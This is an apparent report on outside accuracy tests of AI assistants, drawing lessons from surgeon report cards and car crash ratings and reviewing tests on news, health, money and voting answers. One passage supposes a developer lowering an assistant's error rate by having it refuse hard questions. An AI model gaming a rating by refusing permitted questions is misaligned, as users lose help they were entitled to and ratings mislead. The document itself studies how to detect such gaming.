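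Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, though they conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have affected neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding just two earlier years of data removed any evidence of an effect, and that such spillovers would also undermine the original comparison. Their argument is stronger. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which may well be right. But without the hospital result, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens.

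An accuracy rating would face the same difficulty. If assistants' scores rose after a tester began publishing them, someone would still have to check whether people were getting fewer wrong answers in ordinary use.

### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

Publishing results can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, first by hospital in New York and later by surgeon in both states. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons who examine a patient can notice risks that the data don't include. A surgeon could therefore improve a published record by turning away patients who looked more likely to die than the data suggested.

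*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. Earlier research in New York had found large improvements, but mostly by looking at patients who had surgery, and surgeons could select those patients. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, because hospitals have little choice about whom they admit in an emergency. They compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere.

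After the report cards appeared, bypass operations shifted from sicker patients to healthier ones. The cards improved the match between patients and hospitals, and NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals. But overall, costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards had made society worse off, at least in the short run. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

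Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI assistant can decline a question, much as a surgeon can decline a risky operation. A developer could therefore lower its assistant's error rate by making it refuse hard questions. A tester can expose this by putting the same fixed list of questions to every assistant and publishing the share each one declined.

### Strengthening one side of the car

Carmakers know in advance how testers will crash their cars. In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour with only the outer quarter of its front, as if it had clipped a tree. The impact largely misses the car's main front structure. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about 10% of cars earned a good grade at first and 40% earned a poor one. Within four years, 13 carmakers had changed the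 structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good grade.

IIHS had placed its crash-test barrier on the driver's side because people often drive without a passenger. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, moved it to the passenger's side and crashed seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for protecting the driver. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating for protecting the passenger. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and a door came open.

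IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that engineers couldn't always see the difference between a car's driver and passenger sides. The Subaru Forester looked symmetrical with its bumper covers off, yet its passenger side was rated only marginal. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to strengthen the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles quickly. This protected drivers, so calling it cheating would be unfair. But buyers who saw a "good" rating had no way of knowing that it applied only to the driver's seat.

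The researchers also repeated an older test, with a wider overlap, on the passenger side of two of the models, including the RAV4, and both did well. IIHS attributed this to countries that drive on the left, which run the test on the opposite side, so a carmaker with one design for the world market has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. It added a passenger-side version in 2017, and by 2023 virtually every car it tested earned a good grade on both sides.

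Euro NCAP's more general answer is to vary its test conditions. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, told journalists that carmakers paid to deliver five stars will naturally design for five stars, and called this "the downside of Euro NCAP". For three decades, most of its crash tests used one speed and one overlap. In *Euro NCAP to stop automakers 'gaming' crash tests with real-world testing*, Smy quotes van Ratingen's plan to define a range of speeds and configurations and test anywhere within it. Euro NCAP has already done this for crash-avoidance technology in 2026 and plans to extend it to crash protection. Its frontal-impact score also now includes sled tests and simulations at three speeds with dummies of different sizes, according to Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection* (2026).

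A carmaker can prepare for the whole range of test conditions, which is what the tester wants, but gains little by preparing for only one of them. Accuracy testers can similarly announce the subjects they will cover but keep the questions private.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Journalists who doubted the idea of crash tests for chatbots pointed out that assistants keep changing after release. Testers can design around this. Cars also receive software updates, which is why Euro NCAP publishes the version it tested. An accuracy test doesn't destroy the product, so a tester can repeat it every week for little more than the cost of marking the answers. Testers would need to repeat it often, because assistants change too much for a star rating to stay valid for six years.

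Another difference is that a crash has a physical outcome, while people can disagree about what is true. Crash testing also involves judgement, since somebody had to decide how much force on a dummy's chest turns the result red. And many facts are about as firm as a sensor reading. Euro NCAP now checks some facts itself. Its testers have begun driving on public roads to see whether cars have the right speed limit information, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026). But there may be no agreed answer on whether a tax cut caused a recession, and marking replies right or wrong would mean rating assistants on whether they share the tester's opinion. Accuracy ratings therefore don't work for questions of that kind, though a tester could still check narrower points, such as whether the figures and quotations in the reply are correct.

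The range of possible uses is a harder problem. A fairly small number of tests covers most kinds of fatal car crash, but people ask AI assistants about anything, so no set of questions can support a single grade that holds for every user. Separate ratings for defined subjects, such as medicines or public services, could still work.

Crash testers also have detailed records of the harm they are trying to prevent. IIHS designed its small overlap test after finding that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good grades on its older test. It could later compare grades on the new test with deaths. Police reports record serious crashes, but nobody files one when a person misses a benefit payment because an assistant gave the wrong deadline. Accuracy testers therefore have to guess which errors do the most damage,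 and they can't yet show that people who use a higher-rated assistant are harmed less. Complaints and samples of users' questions could help, but they would be much weaker evidence than a national register of road deaths.

### Would people act on an accuracy rating?

People sometimes act on ratings, especially when they see them while choosing. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that adding the city's existing hygiene scores to restaurants' Yelp pages cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

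The evidence on car buyers is less consistent. After one announcement of crash ratings, Subaru dealers reported selling 14% more Foresters than in the week before. But when the American television programme *Dateline* broadcast IIHS crash tests, neither market shares nor share prices changed. The form of the rating may matter. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller simulated the American car market and found that buyers would choose differently if they saw a continuous safety score instead of a few coarse grades, but real buyers may pay less attention to ratings than simulated buyers do.

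All of this evidence comes from other products, and people who use AI may respond less to ratings. In the Reuters Institute's survey, far more users valued speed and ease than reliability. Car buyers are also about to spend thousands of pounds, which gives them a reason to check ratings that people using a free chatbot don't have. Schools, hospitals and government departments that buy assistants in bulk may respond more.

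A rating could work even if few people read it, as long as developers dislike coming last. Carmakers redesigned 97 vehicles for the small overlap test in four years, even though there is little evidence that crash ratings affect sales. An app that offers several models could cheaply test whether ordinary users would respond to ratings by showing half its users an accuracy grade beside each model and counting how many of them switch.

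## What have outside tests found about answers on the news?

Outside testers have reported failure rates from about 5% to 90% for AI assistants' answers about the news. The range is wide mostly because the tests differ. Assistants with web search usually answer plain questions about that day's news correctly. They do much worse when a question contains a false detail or concerns a rumour that nobody has debunked yet. Their scores drop further if the tester also counts political leaning and weak sources as failures.

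### Plain questions about the day's news

The most favourable results come from a Stanford University test described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Each day for two weeks in February 2026, researchers produced 25 multiple-choice questions from the stories that each of six BBC services had published that day. The services publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The questions asked for details such as an exact figure, a place or the name of a source. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions.

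About 12% of the 12,600 answers were wrong. The best three systems, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, had error rates between 4.4% and 6.3%. Multiple choice makes the task easier because the right answer is among the options and even a guess may be correct. When the chatbots had to write their own answers, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points, though their ranking stayed the same. If the drop were equal for all of them, a chatbot that scored 95% with options would score about 78% without them.

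Most errors began with the search. In 39% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had not found a relevant page, and in another 33% it had found a page on the same topic with different facts. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%. The researchers marked this wrong because the BBC story was their reference, but the industry site may have been right, so some of the answers marked wrong could be true. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, about ten points below the next-lowest language, largely because searches in Hindi often returned English pages.

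Writing the questions from BBC stories also put some developers at a disadvantage. The BBC tells AI companies not to copy its site automatically and has threatened some with legal action. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude never did and GPT-5 almost never did. Grok's high score may therefore be partly due to its access to the pages the questions came from. Access can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher and cited the BBC in only 6.9% of its answers.

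### A false detail in the question

People often misremember what they ask about. To imitate this, for four days the Stanford researchers changed one detail in each of the American and Canadian questions. For Eastmere's parking permits, they might have asked who announced the rise to £90, when the new price was £75. A good assistant would either correct the £90 or find the right facts anyway.

Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on multiple-choice questions under normal conditions. When the questions contained false details, Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%. Only about 100 questions were altered, but a drop of that size is too large to be luck. Noticing the false detail did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out 78% and answered 46% correctly. Grok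 noticed fewer than either, but its search often found the correct facts anyway. The scores may slightly understate how useful the models were, because a user warned about the false detail would have learned something even if the final answer was wrong.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, builds entire tests from false claims. It picks claims that are spreading online and that its staff can prove false. It then writes prompts in the style of an innocent user who wants to know whether the claim is true, a user who already assumes it is, and a "malign actor" who wants help spreading it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* responds to critics who call the last two kinds of prompt unfair by saying that real people use chatbots in all three ways.

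The three styles of prompt measure different things. An assistant that writes a propaganda article on request has failed to prevent misuse, which is a real fault, but it has not misled the person who asked. An average across the three styles is therefore hard to apply to any particular user. Separate figures for each style would be more useful, and those for the innocent prompts would come closest to measuring accuracy.

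NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The test used ten claims, so with one prompt in each of three styles it would have produced 330 answers. NewsGuard normally publishes only the average, arguing that all the chatbots share the same weaknesses and that naming the worst would distract from them. That is sensible for campaigning for changes across the industry, but an average doesn't help somebody choose between two chatbots. NewsGuard (2025) did name the chatbots in its August 2025 audit, explaining that it by then had a year of data on each company, and it says that it may start to publish individual scores.

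That audit's results also depend heavily on how refusals are counted. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that the chatbots gave false information 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they began searching the web for current events. If every other answer corrected the false claim, the share of corrections rose from 51% to 65%. The change helped people who wanted the claim corrected but hurt those who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. Among answered prompts, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, although the prompts previously declined were probably harder.

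In a later NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The audit counted refusals as failures, and the gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The share of their answers that contained propaganda was therefore well below 53%.

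### Assistants and search engines

People who don't ask a chatbot about a rumour will probably use a search engine instead. The American public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare chatbots with search engines, and published the results in August as *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The two organisations took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July, NewsGuard's researchers typed all 30 questions into the six chatbots that Americans use most, all with web access, while NPR collected results from four search engines.

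NPR checked whether each answer began by rejecting the false story, whether it analysed the story or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It counted an answer as a debunk if it met all three conditions, a complete failure if it met none, and "muddled" otherwise. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All the chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

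For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story in any way. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. This standard was lenient on search engines, because one sound link was enough to pass, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have worsened the search engines' average on questions about Ukraine.

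The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary links below them. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them. The two are hard to compare because Google produced a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half. Even a true summary may be hard to check. In a paper cited by NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews had no support in the listed sources. Only a small fraction of those claims were made up, and the rest lacked a citation.

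Google objected that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The first objection has some force, since NPR counted muddled answers as failures when it reported how many stories the chatbots debunked. But some of the context was easy to miss. Meta AI falsely told NewsGuard that the magazine Le Point had reported a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, and didn't warn that it couldn't confirm the numbers until the sixth paragraph of its answer. Google is right that the results shouldn't be read as an error rate for everyday questions, but it is still useful to know how a product performs in situations most users never face, as with crash tests for cars.

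Microsoft and Google changed some of their products' responses after seeing the results. Bing no longer produces a summary for the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft, so repeating the test with the same questions would overstate how much the products had improved.

### Rumours that nobody has checked yet

From February 2026, Full Fact tested assistants at an even less favourable moment, just before it published its article debunking a claim. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were investigating and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, then asked again after the article was published.

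In five months, Full Fact listed 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Many involved more than one model, and the list contains 67 wrong answers. Grok was involved in 23 of the 33 earlier errors and ChatGPT in nine. Most models described an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair window as real. Grok described a clip of a fire in Glasgow as showing Tel Aviv under Iranian missile attack. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv and gave a false date and street name.

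Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its 39 errors or tell whether the models usually or rarely failed. More than three-quarters of the errors concern pictures or videos, and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts, not the image files. A model that can't open a link can't examine the picture, but it should say so. Answering confidently about a picture it hasn't seen is a serious error.

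OpenAI and Google also complained that Full Fact had used their APIs rather than their apps. This is a fair criticism, particularly because two of the three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. Google added that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the assistant "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when fact checks of the claims were online, so the retest is little evidence of what a user would have read on the day a rumour began to spread.

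Publishing the articles seems to have helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer afterwards, and several corrected answers on other subjects cited Full Fact. Some of the changes may have been due to chance, but the citations are good evidence that the articles contributed. However, two Gemini models still said that a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Grok withdrew an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

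Full Fact's results look very different from Stanford's, although both tests involved fresh news and Grok was among the best performers at Stanford. Every question in the Stanford test came from a BBC story that was already online. Full Fact asked about claims before its own debunking appeared, when in some cases there may have been no reliable page for a search to find. A working paper by the Zurich researcher Morgan Wack, which NPR describes, similarly found that AI tools are wrong more often where dubious sources are plentiful and good ones scarce. "Breaking news" is therefore too broad a category for testers to use, because assistants can do much better on an hours-old claim if a reputable outlet has covered it.

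### Leaning and sources as well as errors

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* opens with the most alarming headline figure, a 90% chance that an answer about the coming American midterm elections was materially flawed. Forum AI, a testing organisation that wants to certify models, put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, on subjects from foreign affairs to consumer questions. AI judges, calibrated against a panel of experts, marked the 12,542 answers for factual accuracy, political neutrality and the quality of their sources.

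Factual errors were much less common than that. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one. By subtraction, about 54% had no factual error but failed for political leaning or sourcing. These can be real faults, but they are more open to dispute than a wrong date, and a voter who reads that 90% of answers are "flawed" will probably assume they are false.

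Across all subjects, about 30% of answers contained a factual error, almost a quarter failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Adding the last two figures to the 36% for elections gives only about 76%, even if no answer failed in two ways. So either election answers failed on neutrality or sources much more often than the average answer, or the 90% includes other weak sources. Forum AI noted, for example, that over 45% of all answers cited a commercial source such as a retailer or an investment bank.

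ChatGPT made a factual error in 9% of its answers, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 41% and Grok in 43%. Some errors would matter to the person asking. For example, Gemini said that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Errors as small as a share price that was off by a few dollars also counted as failures.

The most accurate model did not have the best sources. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, but more than four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. ChatGPT was by far the most accurate, but 51% of its foreign policy answers cited a state-controlled outlet. A combined score would have hidden both results. In a neutrality test with two prompts about voter ID laws, ChatGPT failed by agreeing with the view each prompt expressed, while Grok took the right-wing position both times.

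### Answers that change overnight

All of the tests so far could miss an assistant that is right on one day and wrong on the next. Full Fact designed its October 2026 benchmark, reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, to catch this by asking the same questions every day for ten weeks. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong price for an Eastmere parking permit on one day in seven, at random. A tester who asks once has an 86% chance of missing the mistake, while one who asks daily for ten weeks would see it about ten times on average.

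The problems were much milder than those in the charity's earlier trial. The chatbots were reliable on many of the 22 questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive subjects, which included voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

More often, the chatbots presented old information as current or left out a necessary qualification. Several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied everywhere. An answer that is accurate for England could lead someone in Scotland to do the wrong thing. A tester would miss this error if the reference answer left out the same exception.

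The trial and the benchmark had different designs, so comparing them does not show that chatbots improved between the summer and October. For the trial, Full Fact chose false or misleading claims that were spreading at the time. The benchmark mostly covered subjects on which official information already existed, and it counted right answers as well as errors.

### Which figures can be compared

| Test | What the questions were like | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
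|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, February 2026 | Multiple choice, from that day's BBC stories | A wrong choice | 12% on average |
| Stanford, altered questions | The same, with one false detail | A wrong final answer | 30% to 81%, depending on the model |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | False claims, in three styles of prompt | Repeating the claim | More than 28% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | False stories spread by states, neutral and leading | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
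| NewsGuard, August 2026 | Pro-China false claims | Failing to debunk, including refusals | 24% for Western chatbots, 53% for Chinese ones |
| NewsBench, all subjects | A wide range of news questions | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| NewsBench, elections | Questions about the midterms | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| NewsBench, elections | The same questions | An error, political leaning or a poor source | 90% |

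Comparisons within a single test are the safest. ChatGPT's 9% and Grok's 43% in NewsBench come from the same prompts and marking, so they are good evidence that ChatGPT made fewer factual errors on those subjects. Stanford's comparison of ordinary and altered questions is also sound.

NewsGuard's monthly figures are weaker evidence of a trend, because each audit uses new claims and the January 2026 audit had only ten. The fall from 35% in August 2025 to 28% in January may reflect progress, but one or two unusually easy claims could account for much of it.

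The two audits of Western chatbots in summer 2026 and NewsGuard's January audit all found failure rates between 24% and about 28%, although they used different claims, prompts and marking. The close agreement is partly luck, but the results still make it reasonable to expect popular Western chatbots to mishandle about a quarter of questions about false claims in circulation. This rate does not apply to questions in general. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025), a Euronews report on NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, stated in its headline that one in three AI answers are false, but that figure applies only to questions about false claims.

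Stanford's 12% and NewsBench's 30% both come from broad sets of news questions, but the two tests scored different units. Each Stanford question asked for one fact, while Forum AI failed a whole answer for a single error. If every answer contains 18 separate claims, and each claim has an independent 98% chance of being right, about 30% of answers (1 − 0.98¹⁸) will contain at least one error. Longer answers are more likely to fail under this rule, even when the extra detail is useful.

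Journalists often overlook the difference between a share of answers and a share of facts. *What happens when you trust AI for news*, in the newsletter Popular Information, compared the European broadcasters' finding that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems with a publication that gets 2% of its facts wrong. An answer can contain several facts, so the gap between the two figures is much smaller than it looks.

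Matching assistants by name is also an unreliable way to compare tests. ChatGPT was the most accurate assistant in NewsBench, but GPT-5, one of the models behind it, came last of four on Stanford's altered questions. Grok was second in Stanford's ordinary test and last in NewsBench. The tests used different versions and tasks, and developers have since replaced many of the models. To estimate how often users get wrong answers about the news, a tester would need a random sample of the questions users ask, and the developers hold those records.

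## What have they found about money, health, voting and public services?

Testers have found many mistakes in AI models' answers about tax, benefits and voting. These answers should be easier to mark than answers about a spreading rumour, because an official page usually has the correct information. The clearest count comes from a test on American voting rules, in which about 14% of the answers from October were wrong or outdated. Other tests produced worse figures, but most of these come from experts' marks for overall quality or from prompts that researchers wrote to provoke mistakes.

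### Expert marks from a consumer magazine

Which?, the British consumer magazine, has come closest to a consumer rating of AI tools. In September 2025 it asked six of them 40 common questions about money, law, health, diet, consumer rights and travel. Researchers used a clean browser each time so earlier searches could not affect the answers. Experts, including staff from the magazine's money and legal helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility". The last criterion covers warnings, such as telling somebody with a health question to ask a doctor.

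In 2026 Which? ran a smaller test on personal finance, putting 15 questions chosen from search trends to the free versions of five tools. The experts again scored the answers on five criteria worth 20 points each, which now included honesty.

| Tool | Overall score, 2025 | Overall score, 2026 money test | Accuracy, 2026 money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
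| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

An accuracy score of 67% is an average of experts' marks, not the share of answers that were right, so an answer with one mistake could still earn most of its points. The overall scores are even less like an error rate, because four of the five criteria measure something other than accuracy. In the money test, Perplexity got only 47% for ethical responsibility. Without that criterion, it would have scored about 63% overall, just ahead of ChatGPT.

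Perplexity fell from first place to joint last between the two tests, but this is poor evidence that it got worse, since both the questions and the criteria had changed. Only three points separated the top four tools in 2025, too little to rank them on 40 questions. Meta AI's last place looks more reliable. Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample. This is a fair criticism of the ranking but a weaker defence of individual errors, such as ChatGPT responding to a question about the best savings rates with a product that did not exist.

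The tools did well on simpler questions. Equity release lets older homeowners borrow against a house or sell part of it, and all five tools correctly named the two main types and pointed out the risks. They also scored well on tips for paying off debt and on the value of the state pension.

Google's AI Overviews and Gemini gave noticeably different answers in 2025. According to Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, AI Overviews did better on law and health, while Gemini did better on money and consumer rights. But an AI Overview appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions, so Which? scaled up the AI Overviews score to make it comparable. The adjustment works only if the 12 unanswered questions were about as hard as the other 28.

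In response to the money test, OpenAI said it had got different results with ChatGPT's search tool switched on. That may well be true, but Laughlin notes that such options are often off by default, and many people will never change the setting.

### Questions made from government web pages

The Open Data Institute's study of British public services covers far more questions. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the government's website, and had a model write questions and reference answers from them. The model wrote on behalf of invented people of different ages, incomes and regions, and copied the style of real requests for advice on Reddit and other forums. After cleaning, 22,066 questions remained.

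No model answered all of them. Seven models answered 7,355 questions each, and four OpenAI models answered a sample of 500. An AI judge then split each answer into single claims and checked them against the facts in the reference answer. If the reference contains K facts, and the model makes n claims of which s have support in the reference, the score is:

precision = s ÷ n

recall = s ÷ K, but never more than 1

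score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, if the reference has 10 facts and 12 of a model's 16 claims have support, precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and the score is about 0.86. The other four claims may be false, or they may be true details that the reference omits.

Average scores ran from 0.75 for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because most of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority were very bad. Both kinds of answer are likely to sound equally sure, so a person with one question about one benefit may not be able to tell which kind they got. The models almost never declined to answer. The highest abstention rate was 1.4%, in the test where they had no example answers to imitate.

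The scores may be too generous. Claude's answers contained on average about 17 more claims than the reference answers, which were around 500 characters long. If a reference had 15 facts and an answer made 32 claims, the answer could score at most 0.64 unless the judge accepted more than 15 of the claims. Claude averaged 0.87, so the judge must often have accepted more claims than the reference had facts. Some answers may have split a single fact into several claims. But the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and it may also have accepted claims that weren't in the reference, which would raise the scores of long-winded models most. Majithia and colleagues compared a sample of its decisions with human ones and found only minor differences. They warn that it may have favoured its own answers, since Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the 11 models tested.

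Some individual errors could cost people money. Computer Weekly reported that Llama 3.1 8B produced the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B got the rules for Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died, so badly wrong that its answer could deter eligible people from claiming. Both are small models that anyone can download, so these examples are weak evidence of what a ChatGPT user would have read.

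### Health prompts designed to strain the models

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarises a study published in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots 10 questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) and collected 250 answers. They chose these subjects because misinformation about them is common. The prompts resembled ordinary health queries, but the researchers worded them to push the models towards false claims or advice that doctors would reject. Some prompts had a fixed set of possible answers, while others were open-ended and usually asked for a list.

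Two experts in each subject graded the answers against criteria set in advance, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. An answer was "problematic" if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The experts also looked for false balance, in which an answer gives unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones, so an answer could be problematic without stating anything false.

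By this standard, 30% of answers were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. They refused to answer only twice.

The researchers acknowledge that their adversarial prompts may have overstated the problem, so the 50% does not measure the chance of getting bad health advice. Newer studies with plainer questions give lower figures. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none, though each gave only 11 answers. Questions about diet still seem harder for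 chatbots. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* examined 290 answers on vegetarian and vegan diets and found some potentially harmful content from all five products tested.

Models newer than those of early 2025 also invent references. None of the five chatbots in the BMJ Open study could produce a fully accurate reference list. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested chatbots on a skin condition and found that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, depending on the question. Claude avoided much of the problem by giving no specific references for 70% of the questions.

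### Voting rules and a dispute over interfaces

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the American non-profit Innovating for the Public Good and its founder, Gardner (2026), published the results of a much larger test in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The test used more than 150,000 answers that the firm Dewey Digital had collected from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. Dewey Digital took its prompts word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions, so they were closer to real use than the health prompts.

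In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate statement of fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Across all the election questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

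Voting questions may be harder for AI assistants because the rules are so local. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) notes that they differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. An assistant can give a voter the wrong deadline even when it has found an official page.

Anthropic disputed the result for Claude, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). The non-profit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

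If the non-profit is right, Anthropic's objection makes little difference, because voters use the web version. The non-profit's reply would be more convincing if it showed the two sets of answers side by side. Of the missing safeguards, a notice sending voters to an official site would not correct a wrong date but would give them a chance to notice it. An instruction containing up-to-date election information could prevent the error. Testers in every field have to choose which interface to test. Here, one answer in three was wrong without the safeguards, and the rate may be lower with them, though nobody knows by how much.

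Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, and that most of these users wanted information, such as how to register.

Counting only false statements can also make an assistant look better than it is. *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI by the American democracy group States United, found that accuracy was improving but answers to common voter questions were still incomplete and inconsistent. The group was particularly concerned that the tools failed to direct voters to official sources.

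### How old the tested models are

Most of these testers named the product but not the model behind it. In reply to the first test, OpenAI told Which? that its latest default model was GPT-5, so ChatGPT was probably running on a version of GPT-5. By the time of the money test, OpenAI was referring to GPT-5.5.

| Test | When | What the testers examined | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
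| BMJ Open study | February 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, DeepSeek | Products still available, on much newer models |
| Which?, 40 questions | September 2025 | Six products | Products still available, on newer models |
| Majithia and colleagues | Published February 2026 | 11 named models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT 5.2 | Newer versions have replaced the commercial models as the current ones; the open ones can still be downloaded |
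| Which?, money | 2026 | Free versions of five products | Products still available, some on newer models |
| Voting test | October 2026 | Seven products | Products still available; Microsoft reports changes to Copilot |

The health study took 14 months to be published, so its ranking of the chatbots was out of date by the time most people read it. However, newer models still make the kinds of mistakes it found.

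### Old rules, foreign rules and false premises

Even products that search the web gave outdated information. In the 2026 money test, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews both quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred a user with a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Old pages stay online, so an assistant has to check whether a newer one has replaced them.

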